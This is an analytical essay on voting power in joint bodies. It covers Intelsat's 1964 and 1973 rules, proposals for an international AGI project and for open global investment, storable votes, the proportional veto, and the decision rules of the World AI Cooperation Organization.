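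The committee had to try to act unanimously. If it failed, most matters needed only a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. But on fourteen subjects, a decision needed 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote. The subjects included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges, shares for new members and the committee's own rules. With all the original members taking part, the United States needed 73.5 points and had to get 12.5 of them from its allies.

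Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, which was not enough, so the United States needed some European votes, but not those of any particular country. Britain and France together had enough, with 14.5 points. The three non-European allies also had enough if either France or Germany joined them. France and Germany together had 12.2 points, which was just short.

The allies held 39 points, so they could block a decision if members with more than 26.5 of those points refused. Britain, France and Germany together had 20.6 and could not block one alone. Europe as a whole had 30.5 and could, but only if it kept the political unity that Chayes described. The European block failed if Britain, France or Germany joined the three non-European allies in siding with the United States.

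### The change after 60 days

A lower threshold applied to some decisions about getting the first global system running. If the committee had not agreed on the type of satellite, a budget, a contract or a launch 60 days after it was proposed, the United States needed only 8.5 points from others. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, while Britain alone had 8.4. The drafters probably chose the number with these shares in mind.

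The table treats Europe as one bloc and the three non-European allies as another. It gives each bloc's share of power on the Banzhaf index.

| Decision | Points needed | United States (61) | Europe (30.5) | Canada, Australia and Japan (8.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | A majority of votes cast | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The fourteen subjects | 73.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Some of these, after 60 days | 69.5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

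For the first 60 days, Europe had a veto and the other three allies had votes but no power. After that, Europe lost its veto, because either Europe or the other three together could supply the votes the United States needed. Europe then had no more power than the other three combined, though it still had more than three times as many votes. It could hold out only for concessions worth about as much to the United States as avoiding a two-month delay, unless the other three also had reasons to refuse.

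Europe kept its veto on matters such as charges and shares for new members, where the threshold stayed at 12.5. This division made sense for the United States, which was in a hurry to get satellites into orbit but could accept a long argument about prices.

The thresholds became easier for the United States to meet as other countries joined. Each was a fixed margin above the American vote, so the United States needed no more additional points when its own share fell. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent, they and the three non-European allies together had 12.5 points, and Europe could no longer block anything without support from at least one of them. If newcomers had reached their 17 per cent limit, the United States could have passed any decision with their support alone, even if all its original partners objected. A rule requiring a fixed share of the total vote would have protected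 those partners better.

The United States also had a veto on the fourteen subjects, since nobody could reach the threshold without it. It had much of the control over proposals too, because Comsat, which cast the American vote, managed the system. Comsat recommended the type of satellite, prepared the annual budgets and evaluated bids for large contracts before the committee voted on them.

Comsat did have to give any committee member the information needed to do the job, and to arrange for technicians from other countries to help assess designs. The allies could also protest by staying away from meetings. A meeting was valid only if members with at least 8.5 points attended in addition to the largest member, so even an ordinary decision needed some allies present. But allies with more than 30.5 points had to be absent to prevent a meeting, and Europe as a whole had exactly 30.5, so it could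 not do this alone.

According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so its votes are little evidence of the allies' influence. The United States got the satellite system it wanted in the biggest early choice. Its satellites stay above a fixed point on the earth and needed cheaper ground stations than satellites in lower orbits, so poorer countries could use them more easily. The Soviet lawyer I. Cheprov thought American monopolists controlled the whole organisation. Doyle replied in *International Satellite Communications and the Law* that the agreements assured every committee member a part in each phase of the work, which was true, but he did not say how large a part.

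### The permanent agreement of 1973

The allies had accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, and those arrangements had to give every party a chance to help set general policy. But the agreement kept the interim rules in force until permanent ones replaced them. The members aimed to replace them by January 1970 but took until February 1973, so the United States kept its majority of the votes three years longer than planned.

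The American negotiators knew they would have to make concessions. In an October 1967 proposal, printed in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, they offered to cap any member's vote at 50 per cent and to require two thirds of the voting power for every substantive decision. The United States would still have had a veto, but it would have needed nearly 17 percentage points of the vote from other members instead of 12.5, and on many more subjects.

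The final terms went further. Under the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), votes on the new board of governors depended on how much each member used the system, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the vote. The board shared any excess equally among the other governors. If the largest member's use entitled it to 52 per cent, for example, twenty other governors would each get an extra 0.6 points, a large gain for a governor with 2 points but a small one for a governor with 10.

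The board could pass a decision of substance with two thirds of the weighted vote, if at least four governors were in favour. It could also pass one with the support of all but three governors, however few votes those supporters had.

If the United States held 40 per cent of the votes, it could still defeat a decision under the two-thirds rule, because the others had at most 60 per cent. But if the others all agreed, they could use the other route, and the United States needed three more governors on its side to block a decision. It had previously been able to decide most things alone, but could now lose a vote on anything. In return, no small group of governors could stop the United States as long as it had enough other support.

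The change also affected arguments about which rule applied. Governors decided procedural questions by simple majority, with one vote each. The chair ruled on whether a question was procedural or substantive, but two thirds of the governors present could overrule the chair, again with one vote each. Without such a rule, a dominant member may be able to move a question into the category that suits it.

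Forethought attributes the American concessions to the value of the early decisions. The United States cared most about the type of satellite and about moving quickly, and it expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. The Europeans also expected that lead to shrink, so they had good reason to accept a poor voting rule at first and bargain again later.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a similar organisation, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but he made them specific so that others could criticise them.

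The project would have nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

Only countries could vote, with votes based on how much equity each held. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15 per cent. The project would reserve 10 per cent for all countries that refrain from training the most advanced models themselves. It would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

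A simple majority would decide most matters, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions would need both two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it) and setting the goals and values its developers train it to follow.

A double majority rule requires a decision to pass both a weighted vote and a count of members. The count stops a large member from deciding alone, and the weighted vote stops many small members from committing the large one against its will. Here the two tests protect different countries, and how much each protects them depends on details that the proposal leaves open.

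### Who could block a major decision

Two thirds of nine founders is six, so the United States would need the support of five of its eight allies. Any four founders could block a decision, so no single ally would have a veto.

The four chip-supply countries (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are just enough to block a decision, and so are the four Five Eyes partners of the United States (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). To find five allies, the United States would therefore need at least one country from each group. If its Five Eyes partners always supported it, it would have to persuade only one chip-supply country, and it could look for the one that asked for the least. The chip-supply countries would have to stick together to get more, much as the Europeans did in 1964.

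The weight test is less reliable because its effect depends on which shares carry votes. The proposal doesn't make clear whether countries could vote with the 10 per cent reserved for them, and nobody can know in advance how much of the 23 per cent would go to companies.

| Shares that carry votes | Total | Two thirds of the total | US share of the votes | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
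| The founders' shares only | 67 | 44.7 | 78% | None |
| Also the 10 points reserved for countries | 77 | 51.3 | 68% | None |
| All equity | 100 | 66.7 | 52% | 14.7 |

The United States would pass the weight test alone if only the founders could vote, or if the reserved shares carried votes and companies bought everything else. It loses this ability only when voting shares total more than 78 points. Until the project had sold many shares to other countries, the count of founders would therefore be the allies' only protection.

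If countries held all the equity and could vote with it, the United States would need 14.7 points from others. The eight allies' 15 points would be just enough if all eight agreed. If one refused, the United States could seek votes from countries outside the founding group, but it would still need five allies to meet the requirement on the number of founders. In every version the United States has a veto, because the others never have more than 48 points.

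If only the founders vote, the United States can win the support of five or more of its eight allies in 93 ways, and it is decisive in all of them. Each ally is decisive in 35 of these, when exactly four of the other seven agree. The Banzhaf index therefore gives the United States 25 per cent of the power and each ally about 9 per cent. If the rule did not also require a minimum number of founders to agree, the United States would have all the power.

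These figures probably overstate the allies' power, because the index assumes that Canada and New Zealand are as likely to vote against Washington as with it. Even so, the difference between 25 and 100 per cent depends on a single clause, which MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out. The draft, an appendix to his proposal, requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions. This may be an oversight, but a government that signed the draft as written would lack most of the protection described in the main text.

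The clause also affects countries outside the founding group. Suppose countries hold all the equity, with the eight allies voting as one bloc and the other countries as another. With the count of founders, the United States and the allies each have 1/2 of the power, and the rest of the world has none. Without the count, the United States has 3/5 and the two blocs have 1/5 each. These figures match Intelsat's before and after the 60 days, with the allies in Europe's place. A large country that bought in later might therefore prefer the draft treaty to the main text.

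### Decisions the United States could make alone

The list of major decisions matters as much as the threshold. The draft treaty adds several to the main text's list, including the choice of company to build the system and amendments to the treaty itself. A policy on how to scale up AI safely would also need two thirds of the vote share. But the list doesn't include starting a larger training run, or using a model inside the project to speed up research, unless that use counts as deployment. The proposal also doesn't specify who settles whether a decision is major. At Intelsat, the chair and governors could do this after 1973. If a simple majority settled it, the United States could decide by itself when it needed its allies' support.

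The draft lists enforcing the treaty among the decisions that need two thirds of the vote share, so the United States could block any action against itself. A rule that disregarded the vote of the member under discussion, like the OSCE's consensus minus one, would prevent this, at least in theory.

A vote in the project would have more effect than most votes in joint bodies, because members would promise not to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations without the project's approval. They would also have to accept checks to confirm that such a model could not automate much AI research. If everyone kept these promises, four founders who blocked a deployment in the project would also stop the United States from deploying a comparable model by itself, but if the United States broke them, the four would stop only the project's own deployment.

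### Split keys and shutdown switches

MacAskill proposes physical safeguards because he doesn't want to rely on promises. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

A standard method called secret sharing could do this for the key. The project would hide the key as a point on a polynomial curve of degree five and give each of the nine founders a different point on the curve. Any six founders could combine their points to reconstruct the curve and recover the key, but five could learn nothing about the key from theirs. Four founders could therefore block recovery of the key by withholding their points, just as four can block a vote.

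But decryption depends on how many founders take part, not how many votes they hold, so six allies could decrypt the weights without the United States even though they could not win a vote to release them. Washington would probably insist that decryption require its participation. The keys also protect a model only in storage. A computer has to decrypt the weights in some form to run the model, and whoever controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy them. Specialised hardware could make this harder, but the allies would need to trust it.

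The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the American government took over the data centres on its territory after the project had built AGI, the allies could in theory turn them off.

The proposal doesn't specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, every ally would have a veto, even over matters that the United States can decide by a simple majority. New Zealand could halt a project in which it might own less than 1 per cent. If several leaders had to act together, no single ally would have a veto, but in a crisis they would have to agree within hours. The allies' power also depends on who can turn the computers back on. If the United States could restart them the next morning, the allies could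 do little more than delay the project.

A government that seizes a data centre can also send engineers to disconnect the switch. The half of the computing power outside the United States may be the better safeguard, because no American official can take it over without crossing a border. The United States would still have the other half, and perhaps a copy of the model.

### Whether the allies' votes would still count later

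The most obvious objection is American dominance, and MacAskill accepts much of it. He calls the membership unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. But he argues that the most likely alternative is an American project, public or private, in which other countries have no vote. The United States would probably not join on terms less favourable to it, and under this proposal it would give up real power over the decisions he considers most important.

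The allies might be able to ask for more than MacAskill suggests. In 1964 the United States could build satellites without European technology, but advanced AI needs chips that American companies can't yet make without machines from the Netherlands and factories in Taiwan. MacAskill suggests that the other countries form a coalition before they approach Washington. They could then offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold some of these. They will have less to bargain with once the United States has the chips it needs, so they should try to settle their voting rights early.

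An AGI project would also need more secrecy than Intelsat, which gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data. Knowledge from an AGI project might help a government or a criminal group build weapons. The project would have to keep secrets across nine governments, and spies could target any of them. Forethought suggests giving full access only to a small founding group, and thinks sharing would be easiest among the Five Eyes countries.

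A member that can't examine a model can't judge whether the model is safe to deploy, so its vote gives it less power than it appears to. In 1964 Comsat had a duty to inform the other members, but MacAskill's draft treaty includes no such duty. Without one, the company that builds the system and the government closest to it would know much more than the countries whose consent they need.

The hardest problem is enforcing commitments after the project succeeds. Forethought asks whether this is technically possible once one member has a decisive strategic advantage, but leaves the question for future work. If AGI gave the United States an overwhelming military or economic lead, the other founders could no longer punish it for ignoring a vote. Intelsat never faced this problem because its telephone satellites could not give any member such a lead.

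The American lead at Intelsat was also shrinking, so a promise to renegotiate was valuable to the allies. MacAskill's draft includes a similar promise, with permanent arrangements due within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Five years after AGI could be far too late if the project has built superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, by then. The party with the system in its data centres might be much stronger than when it signed the treaty. A weaker party should probably insist on the best terms it can get at the start and not count on improving them later.

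### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead proposes leaving development to one or more companies and encouraging people, funds and governments worldwide to buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies, strengthen their internal governance and reduce the risk that it or a later government would seize foreign investors' property. Bostrom argues that this would be more practical than a project modelled on Intelsat, especially if AGI is near, because companies, stock markets and company law already exist.

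The weaker party's main protection would be a claim to some of the profits. A country whose pension funds own 2 per cent of the company would get 2 per cent of its dividends even if nobody there won a vote. This would make another country's lead easier to accept, and it would not require agreement on a list of founders. Investors could also sell their shares if they disliked the company's direction, but they would give up their share of the profits and might not influence anyone.

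Shares give their holders less influence over decisions than the founders' votes do in MacAskill's plan. If one shareholder has more than half the votes and a simple majority decides, every other shareholder has a Banzhaf index of zero. Company law often requires a larger majority for a few major steps, such as a merger, but the managers and the board normally decide whether to deploy a new model. Foreign shareholders' votes also couldn't stop the host government from changing the regulations or taking over the company. Bostrom's safeguards against seizure depend largely on that government's respect for property rights.

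MacAskill worries that the international project he proposes would be slower, make worse decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated private development, which he sees as one of the main alternatives. Competing companies would spread power out, but he thinks their race would leave less time to deal with safety problems. A government that mainly fears missing out on the wealth from AGI could reasonably prefer Bostrom's shares. One that fears what the owner of an AGI might do to it would get more from a right to block deployment, provided the right still worked after the system was built.

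## Stored votes and shared-out vetoes: letting a minority win sometimes

If the other members always agree with each other, weighted votes don't help the fishing cooperative, even on the decisions that matter most to it. Two other rules can give a permanent minority like this a few wins. Stored votes let it concentrate its voting power on the decisions it cares about most, and a proportional veto lets it strike the worst options off a list.

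### Saving votes for an important decision

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005. Each member receives votes for a series of yes-or-no decisions and can save some for later ones. The side that casts more votes on a decision wins it.

Suppose the harbour board has five seats, three for the port company and two for the cooperative, and the two sides disagree about everything. The board must decide on quay fees, lighting and the dredging date. Each member secretly spreads three votes over the three decisions, so the company has nine votes and the cooperative six. The points show how much each member gains from winning.

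| Decision | Points per company member | Points per cooperative member | Company's votes | Cooperative's votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quay fees | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | Company |
| Lighting | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Company |
| Dredging date | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | Cooperative |

Under ordinary majority voting, the company would win everything by three votes to two. Its members would gain 6 points each, or 18 in total, and the cooperative's members would gain nothing. With stored votes, the company's members gain 5 points each and the cooperative's gain 3, so the total rises to 21. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) uses the same point values in an example with 55 voters against 45.

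A win for the cooperative can also lower the total. The cooperative has two members and the company has three, so the total rises only if each cooperative member cares more than 1.5 times as much as each company member.

The cooperative also has to be hard to predict. If the company knew the plan in the table, it could win all three decisions by casting 1, 3 and 5 votes. But if the cooperative expected that, it could put all six votes on dredging and win there. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017), in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, studied this kind of game in the laboratory. Minority players understood that they had to concentrate their votes unpredictably, and they won as often as theory predicted even though they didn't follow its exact strategies.

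A small minority needs a long series of decisions to win even one. If the majority spreads its votes evenly, a minority with a share *s* of the votes can win one decision only if the series has more than (1 − *s*)/*s* decisions. With 40 per cent of the votes it needs two decisions, with 18 per cent it needs five, and with 10 per cent it needs ten. A small member of a joint body that makes only a few big decisions may therefore never win one.

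### How often minorities won in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested stored votes on 167 students at three American universities. Most sessions used committees of three majority players and two minority players, and the two groups wanted opposite results on every proposal. Each committee voted on two proposals in turn. Each player had a regular vote for each proposal and two bonus votes to use on either. A computer drew a number from 1 to 100 to set how much a player would earn by winning each vote. Players saw their second number only after the first vote, so they had to decide whether to use bonus votes on the first proposal without knowing how much they would want them for the second.

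When the computer drew a separate number for each player, minorities of two won about 15 per cent of the decisions. When all the players on a side had the same number, they won 20 to 25 per cent, because they wanted to use their bonus votes at the same time. Under majority voting they would have won none. Even so, minority players earned at most 45 per cent as much per head as majority players.

The effect on total earnings was mixed. The experimenters used a scale on which 0 is the expected result of tossing a coin for each decision, and 100 is the result if the side with more at stake always wins. With separate numbers, stored votes scored almost 10 points lower than majority voting, a bigger loss than the 4 points theory predicted. With shared numbers, they scored 2 points higher, a smaller gain than the 7 points theory predicted. A single government's delegation is probably closer to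 the shared-numbers case, since its members have the same priorities. A coalition of several weaker parties may be closer to the case with separate numbers.

Players often cast more or fewer votes than they should have according to the theory. But they usually cast more votes when they had more to gain, and this was enough to keep the results fairly close to the predictions.

### A test on student elections

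In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how much each player cares. In *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2010) instead studied preferences that people already had. During the 2006 student elections at two schools of Columbia University, they asked voters to rate the importance of several two-candidate contests from 1 to 10 and to say where they would use a single bonus vote. The bonus vote was hypothetical because the organisers didn't let the researchers change the real voting system.

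Bonus votes would not have changed any result among the 778 students in the sample. An upset was most likely in the contest for academic affairs representative at Columbia College. The leading candidate had 230 supporters in the sample and the other had 195, but the second group cared more, with an average rating of 6.1 against 4.9. They also cast more bonus votes, 38 against 30, but their candidate still lost by 233 votes to 260.

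Two sets of elections are too few to show how often a bonus vote would matter, so the researchers created 10,000 imaginary electorates for each school by drawing repeatedly at random from the students' answers. At Columbia College, the less popular side won at least one contest in 11 to 29 per cent of these electorates, depending on how students used their bonus votes. Total welfare, measured by the ratings, rose in at least 86 per cent of those cases. At the School of General Studies, where the two sides felt about equally strongly, the less popular side won a contest about 15 per cent of the time. Total welfare rose in at most 72 per cent of those cases, and it fell slightly on average if students used the bonus vote as they had said they would.

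The results therefore support stored votes mainly for minorities that care unusually strongly. They are weaker evidence about permanent minorities, because many voters on the less popular side of one contest could have been on the winning side of another. At Columbia College, though, supporters of the losing academic affairs candidate also tended to lose the other contests.

### Striking options off a list

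A proportional veto can protect a minority in a single decision, provided that there are enough options. The economist Hervé Moulin proposed it in 1981, building on a procedure by Dennis Mueller in which each voter in turn strikes out one option. Under the rule in Moulin's *The proportional veto principle* (1981), a group can strike out a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters. With *m* options and *n* voters, a group of *k* voters can strike

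⌈*mk*/*n*⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This is always slightly less than the group's exact share, so separate groups can never strike out the whole list between them.

Suppose the five-seat harbour board is choosing among six dredging dates: weeks 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The company prefers earlier dates and the cooperative later ones. For the cooperative's two members, 6 × 2/5 is 2.4, which rounds up to 3, and they can strike one fewer than that, or two dates. By the same rule, the company's three members can strike three. The cooperative removes weeks 0 and 2, the company removes weeks 6, 8 and 10, and the board dredges in week 4.

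A majority vote would have chosen week 0. With an ordinary veto and nothing to trade, the cooperative could have rejected every new date and kept last year's, week 6. With a proportional veto, it can strike the dates it likes least, but it has too few strikes to remove them all, so it can't keep the board from deciding.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example where this protection seems more useful for some decisions than others. Sixty people rank three options in the order A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. A majority would choose A, but the forty can strike A and the sixty can strike C, which leaves B. If the options are meeting times, B lets most people attend. If they are terms for ending an armed conflict, A is unlikely to stop the fighting. But if they are candidates for president, 60 per cent of the public might constantly oppose B,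 so A may be the better choice.

People already use limited strikes in some disputes. Casella et al. (2006) mention peremptory challenges, which let lawyers reject a set number of possible jurors without giving a reason. According to Ianovski and Kondratev, when two sides choose an arbitrator, nearly all the usual methods pick a name that would survive a proportional veto. With five names, each side could strike two.

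In a yes-or-no decision, the proportional veto works like majority voting and gives a minority no power, because a group needs more than half the voters to strike one of the two options. A group with 18 per cent of the votes can strike nothing from a list of five options and only one from a list of six. The proportional veto therefore suits a joint body that chooses from a long list. Stored votes are better for one that votes yes or no on many proposals.

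### Using the agenda to drain votes

Stored votes create a new reason to control the agenda, because a party that has used up its votes can't defend itself later. In *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, Casella (2011) examined whether a chair could exploit this by choosing the order of a known set of proposals. In theory, the order could help the chair a little by revealing which proposal the chair cared about most, so that others would not compete for it. In the laboratory, players mostly missed these signals, and being chair changed a player's earnings by less than 1 per cent.

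Casella suspected that a chair who also chose which proposals came to a vote might gain little more, but left that question for later work. A stronger party that can repeat, invent or merge proposals probably has much more power.

On the harbour board, the company could repeat the dredging proposal. Suppose it casts three votes for spring dredging and the cooperative defeats it with four. The cooperative now has two votes left and the company has six. If the company proposes a slightly different spring date the next week, it can win by three votes to two.

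The company could also invent a threat by proposing to halve the cooperative's berths, even though it doesn't care about them. The cooperative would have to either risk losing the berths or spend votes to defeat the proposal, leaving it fewer votes for dredging.

The company can also get its way by merging decisions. If it puts fees, lighting and dredging into one package, there is only one vote, which it wins by nine to six, and the cooperative has no other decision to save its votes for.

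The board could limit these tactics by fixing the list of decisions before it hands out votes and barring defeated proposals until the next round. Someone other than the company would have to judge whether a new proposal was really an old one, or whether two matters belonged together.

The proportional veto has a similar weakness, because whoever writes the list of options can fill it with near-copies. If the company offers only the first six days of April, the cooperative can strike two of them, but the board will still dredge in spring.

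### Hiding what matters

Members may also gain by misrepresenting their preferences. With stored votes, a member can't get extra votes by claiming to care about everything, but it can pretend to care about one decision so that others waste votes on it.

Under a proportional veto, members may leave an option that everyone dislikes for others to remove. Suppose a regatta makes week 10 the worst date for both sides. If the cooperative expects the company to strike week 10, it will use its own strikes on weeks 0 and 2. If the company reasons the same way, it will strike weeks 4, 6 and 8, leaving only week 10. Taking turns in public would prevent this, but the side that went first could still leave week 10 for the other to remove. The calculations needed for such tactics are not much of an obstacle. Ianovski and Kondratev show that a computer can efficiently find a useful false ranking, at least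 for a voter who always expects the worst of the surviving options to win.

### Choosing what an AI system says or does

Researchers have recently applied the proportional veto to AI systems that must serve people who disagree. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) use it to choose a statement that a divided group could accept. They criticise the Habermas machine, an AI system that writes such statements from people's opinions, because its voting rule can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. Suppose an AI model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, and everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable, the machine's voting rule will choose the insult. Under a proportional veto, slightly more than 1 per cent of the people could block it, because they prefer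 the other 99 per cent of the statements.

Their method takes a random sample of statements, then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes that person's least favourite until one statement is left. The sample needed does not grow with the population, but halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many statements. The researchers tested the method on preferences generated by ChatGPT for imaginary people, so the results may not carry over to real groups. As on the harbour board, the protection also depends on who supplies the options, because the minority could not strike every insult if a model wrote mostly insults.

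*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers an AI system that acts for several people with different goals. Adding up how much each person values an outcome is unreliable, because doubling one person's numbers can change the result even if their preferences stay the same. A proportional veto avoids this problem by using only rankings. The paper treats the system's possible behaviours as a space and lets a group block a share of it in proportion to the group's size. In the paper's experiments, however, a different fairness rule looked especially appealing.

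### Why states have rarely agreed to this

Cumulative voting is the closest relative of stored votes in regular use. It lets people electing several representatives give more than one vote to the same candidate. Some American companies and local governments use it, and American courts have recommended it to protect minorities. *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) reports laboratory evidence for both effects. Sovereign states would have to agree to such a rule, though, because a court can't impose it on them as it can on a town.

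Sovereign states have seldom accepted schemes like these. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, argue that many international organisations could not exist without giving members some kind of veto, because members are sovereign and decisions are hard to enforce. A state with a veto would be exchanging guaranteed protection for occasional wins, and a state that usually wins has little reason to give up any decisions. Casella and colleagues point out that members of a permanent majority would not even trade votes with the minority, because they already win everything.

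A stronger party might still accept stored votes if it needed the weaker one's cooperation. It could protect its most important decision, as the port company could by casting seven votes against the cooperative's six. The company would then have only two votes left for the other decisions. The stronger party would also tend to lose where it cared least, so it would have less reason to ignore the result and act alone. In the first example, each company member loses only 1 point if the company loses the dredging vote, so even modest help from the cooperative could make the defeat worth accepting.

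## Joint AI bodies between states

States that set up joint bodies on AI have chosen more familiar rules than stored votes or strikes. In the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated, each member has one vote, and members seek consensus before voting. The UN's new AI bodies let every member state speak but can't bind any of them. The United States and China have also started their own talks, which exclude other states.

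### How WAICO decides

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. China is the stronger party because it could go on developing AI without WAICO, whereas most other members have limited technology of their own.

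A council of all the members makes the decisions. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the procedure in a commentary on the agreement:

1. At least two thirds of all members must attend the council's plenary session.
2. Those present try to reach consensus.
3. If they can't do so "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two thirds of the members present and voting.

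A small state can therefore delay a decision while the efforts continue, but it can't block one permanently by itself. China can't either, which is unusual for an organisation's founder and host. At Intelsat in 1964, by contrast, the other members could not outvote the United States on any decision.

The weight of an objection depends on who decides that members have exhausted every effort to agree. Magliveras notes that WAICO's agreement doesn't detail the chair's powers, and expects the council's rules of procedure to do so. A lone objector can do little more than speak if the chair can call a vote after one afternoon of talks, but every member has something close to a veto if members feel obliged to keep talking for years. The same uncertainty surrounds the fallback vote at the nuclear non-proliferation conferences.

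### Counting a blocking minority

With 29 members, the quorum is 20. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could then carry a decision, but 13 out of 20 is only 65 per cent, so a decision needs 14 votes if all 20 members vote. Thirteen would be enough if one member abstained, provided that WAICO, like the UN, does not count abstaining members as voting.

The table shows how many votes a proposal needs to pass and how many opponents it takes to block it, first if only a quorum attends and then if everyone does. The numbers are for votes in which nobody abstains.

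| Members | Quorum | Votes needed with a quorum | Opponents who can block it | Votes needed with all present | Opponents who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 26 | 13 |

Low attendance and abstentions both make blocking easier for the opponents who do vote. If all 29 members attend and five abstain, only 24 votes count, and nine opponents are enough to block instead of ten.

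Opponents can also block a proposal by staying away. If ten of the 29 members were absent, the remaining 19 would be one short of a quorum. This takes as many countries as voting no, but it may suit a government that doesn't want to oppose China openly. The opponents would need to agree on one method, though. If five stayed away and five voted no, the other 19 could easily pass the proposal.

African countries have the best chance of forming a blocking minority. SESEC lists 37 of the members, and 13 of them are African, which is just enough to block a decision if everyone votes. The ten African countries among the original 29 were also just enough. If one of the 13 abstained, the other 12 would fall short, so a proposal's supporters would need to win over only one. The five Latin American and Caribbean members and the three European members could not block a decision even together.

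These calculations matter only if WAICO, unlike the WTO, actually votes. Even without a vote, a blocking minority still has some influence, because the other members know they can't win one and so have more reason to compromise.

### The first three members

The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily. On 18 November, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government had accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that both the Russian decree and the agreement took effect on 26 November. It doesn't mention a third ratification, which the agreement would have needed, so the date may apply only to the decree.

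Magliveras worries that with three members, two could form a quorum and one could then decide alone. This can happen only if the other abstains. If both vote, they must agree, because one vote out of two is less than two thirds. If all three vote, any two can outvote the third, even if the third is China.

A more serious problem is that a few early members could make rules for everyone who joins later. The council has to adopt financial regulations and settle each member's annual contribution, and it presumably writes its own rules of procedure. It also approves new applications for membership. The rules it makes stay in force until it changes them. If all 38 founders eventually joined, changing a rule would take 26 votes, so 13 members who liked the old rule could keep it.

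A weak state that wants influence in WAICO therefore has a good reason to ratify early. Suppose every member is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, and nobody abstains. With three members, each member's vote decides the result half the time. With 38, it decides the result about 1.3 per cent of the time. The real figures would differ because members don't vote at random, but joining early would probably still be an advantage.

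The first members could reduce this advantage. The council may give observer status to non-member states, so it could invite the other signatories to comment before it adopts anything lasting. It could also adopt temporary rules that expire when, say, twenty countries have joined. Those rules would need a firm end date as well, which Intelsat's interim rules lacked.

### What equal votes leave to China

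Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS countries, points out in Kommersant that equal votes do not give members an equal role in preparing decisions. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The agreement requires regional balance in choosing the chair and staffing the secretariat, but it does not require rotation between regions. It also creates no permanent, independent source of scientific advice, although WAICO plans to help align technical standards for AI. A small country with few AI specialists may have to rely on the secretariat or on China to explain what a proposed standard would do.

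Money could matter as much as expertise. WAICO's annual contributions follow the Universal Postal Union's classes, which include one for the least developed countries, and may also take into account members' ability to pay. A poor member can therefore pay little and still have a full vote. But WAICO can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. Sytnik notes that the agreement neither limits how much one donor can give nor requires a public list of donations. Thirteen members could block a gift from a Chinese company, but countries that hope to benefit from it have little reason to.

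China also controls most of what members hope to get. It has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and offered a weather-warning system to 30 countries. A two-thirds majority could adopt a text that China disliked but could not make China provide more computing power. China could also offer the same help to each country separately.

The other members' bargaining power comes from what China wants from them. Sytnik describes WAICO as part of China's long effort to spread its technical standards, and asks whether China can keep presenting itself as a representative of poorer countries while being one of the two leading AI powers. The other members can help or hurt both aims. If a third of them refused to support a Chinese standard, the vote would fail, and China would find it harder to describe the standard as theirs.

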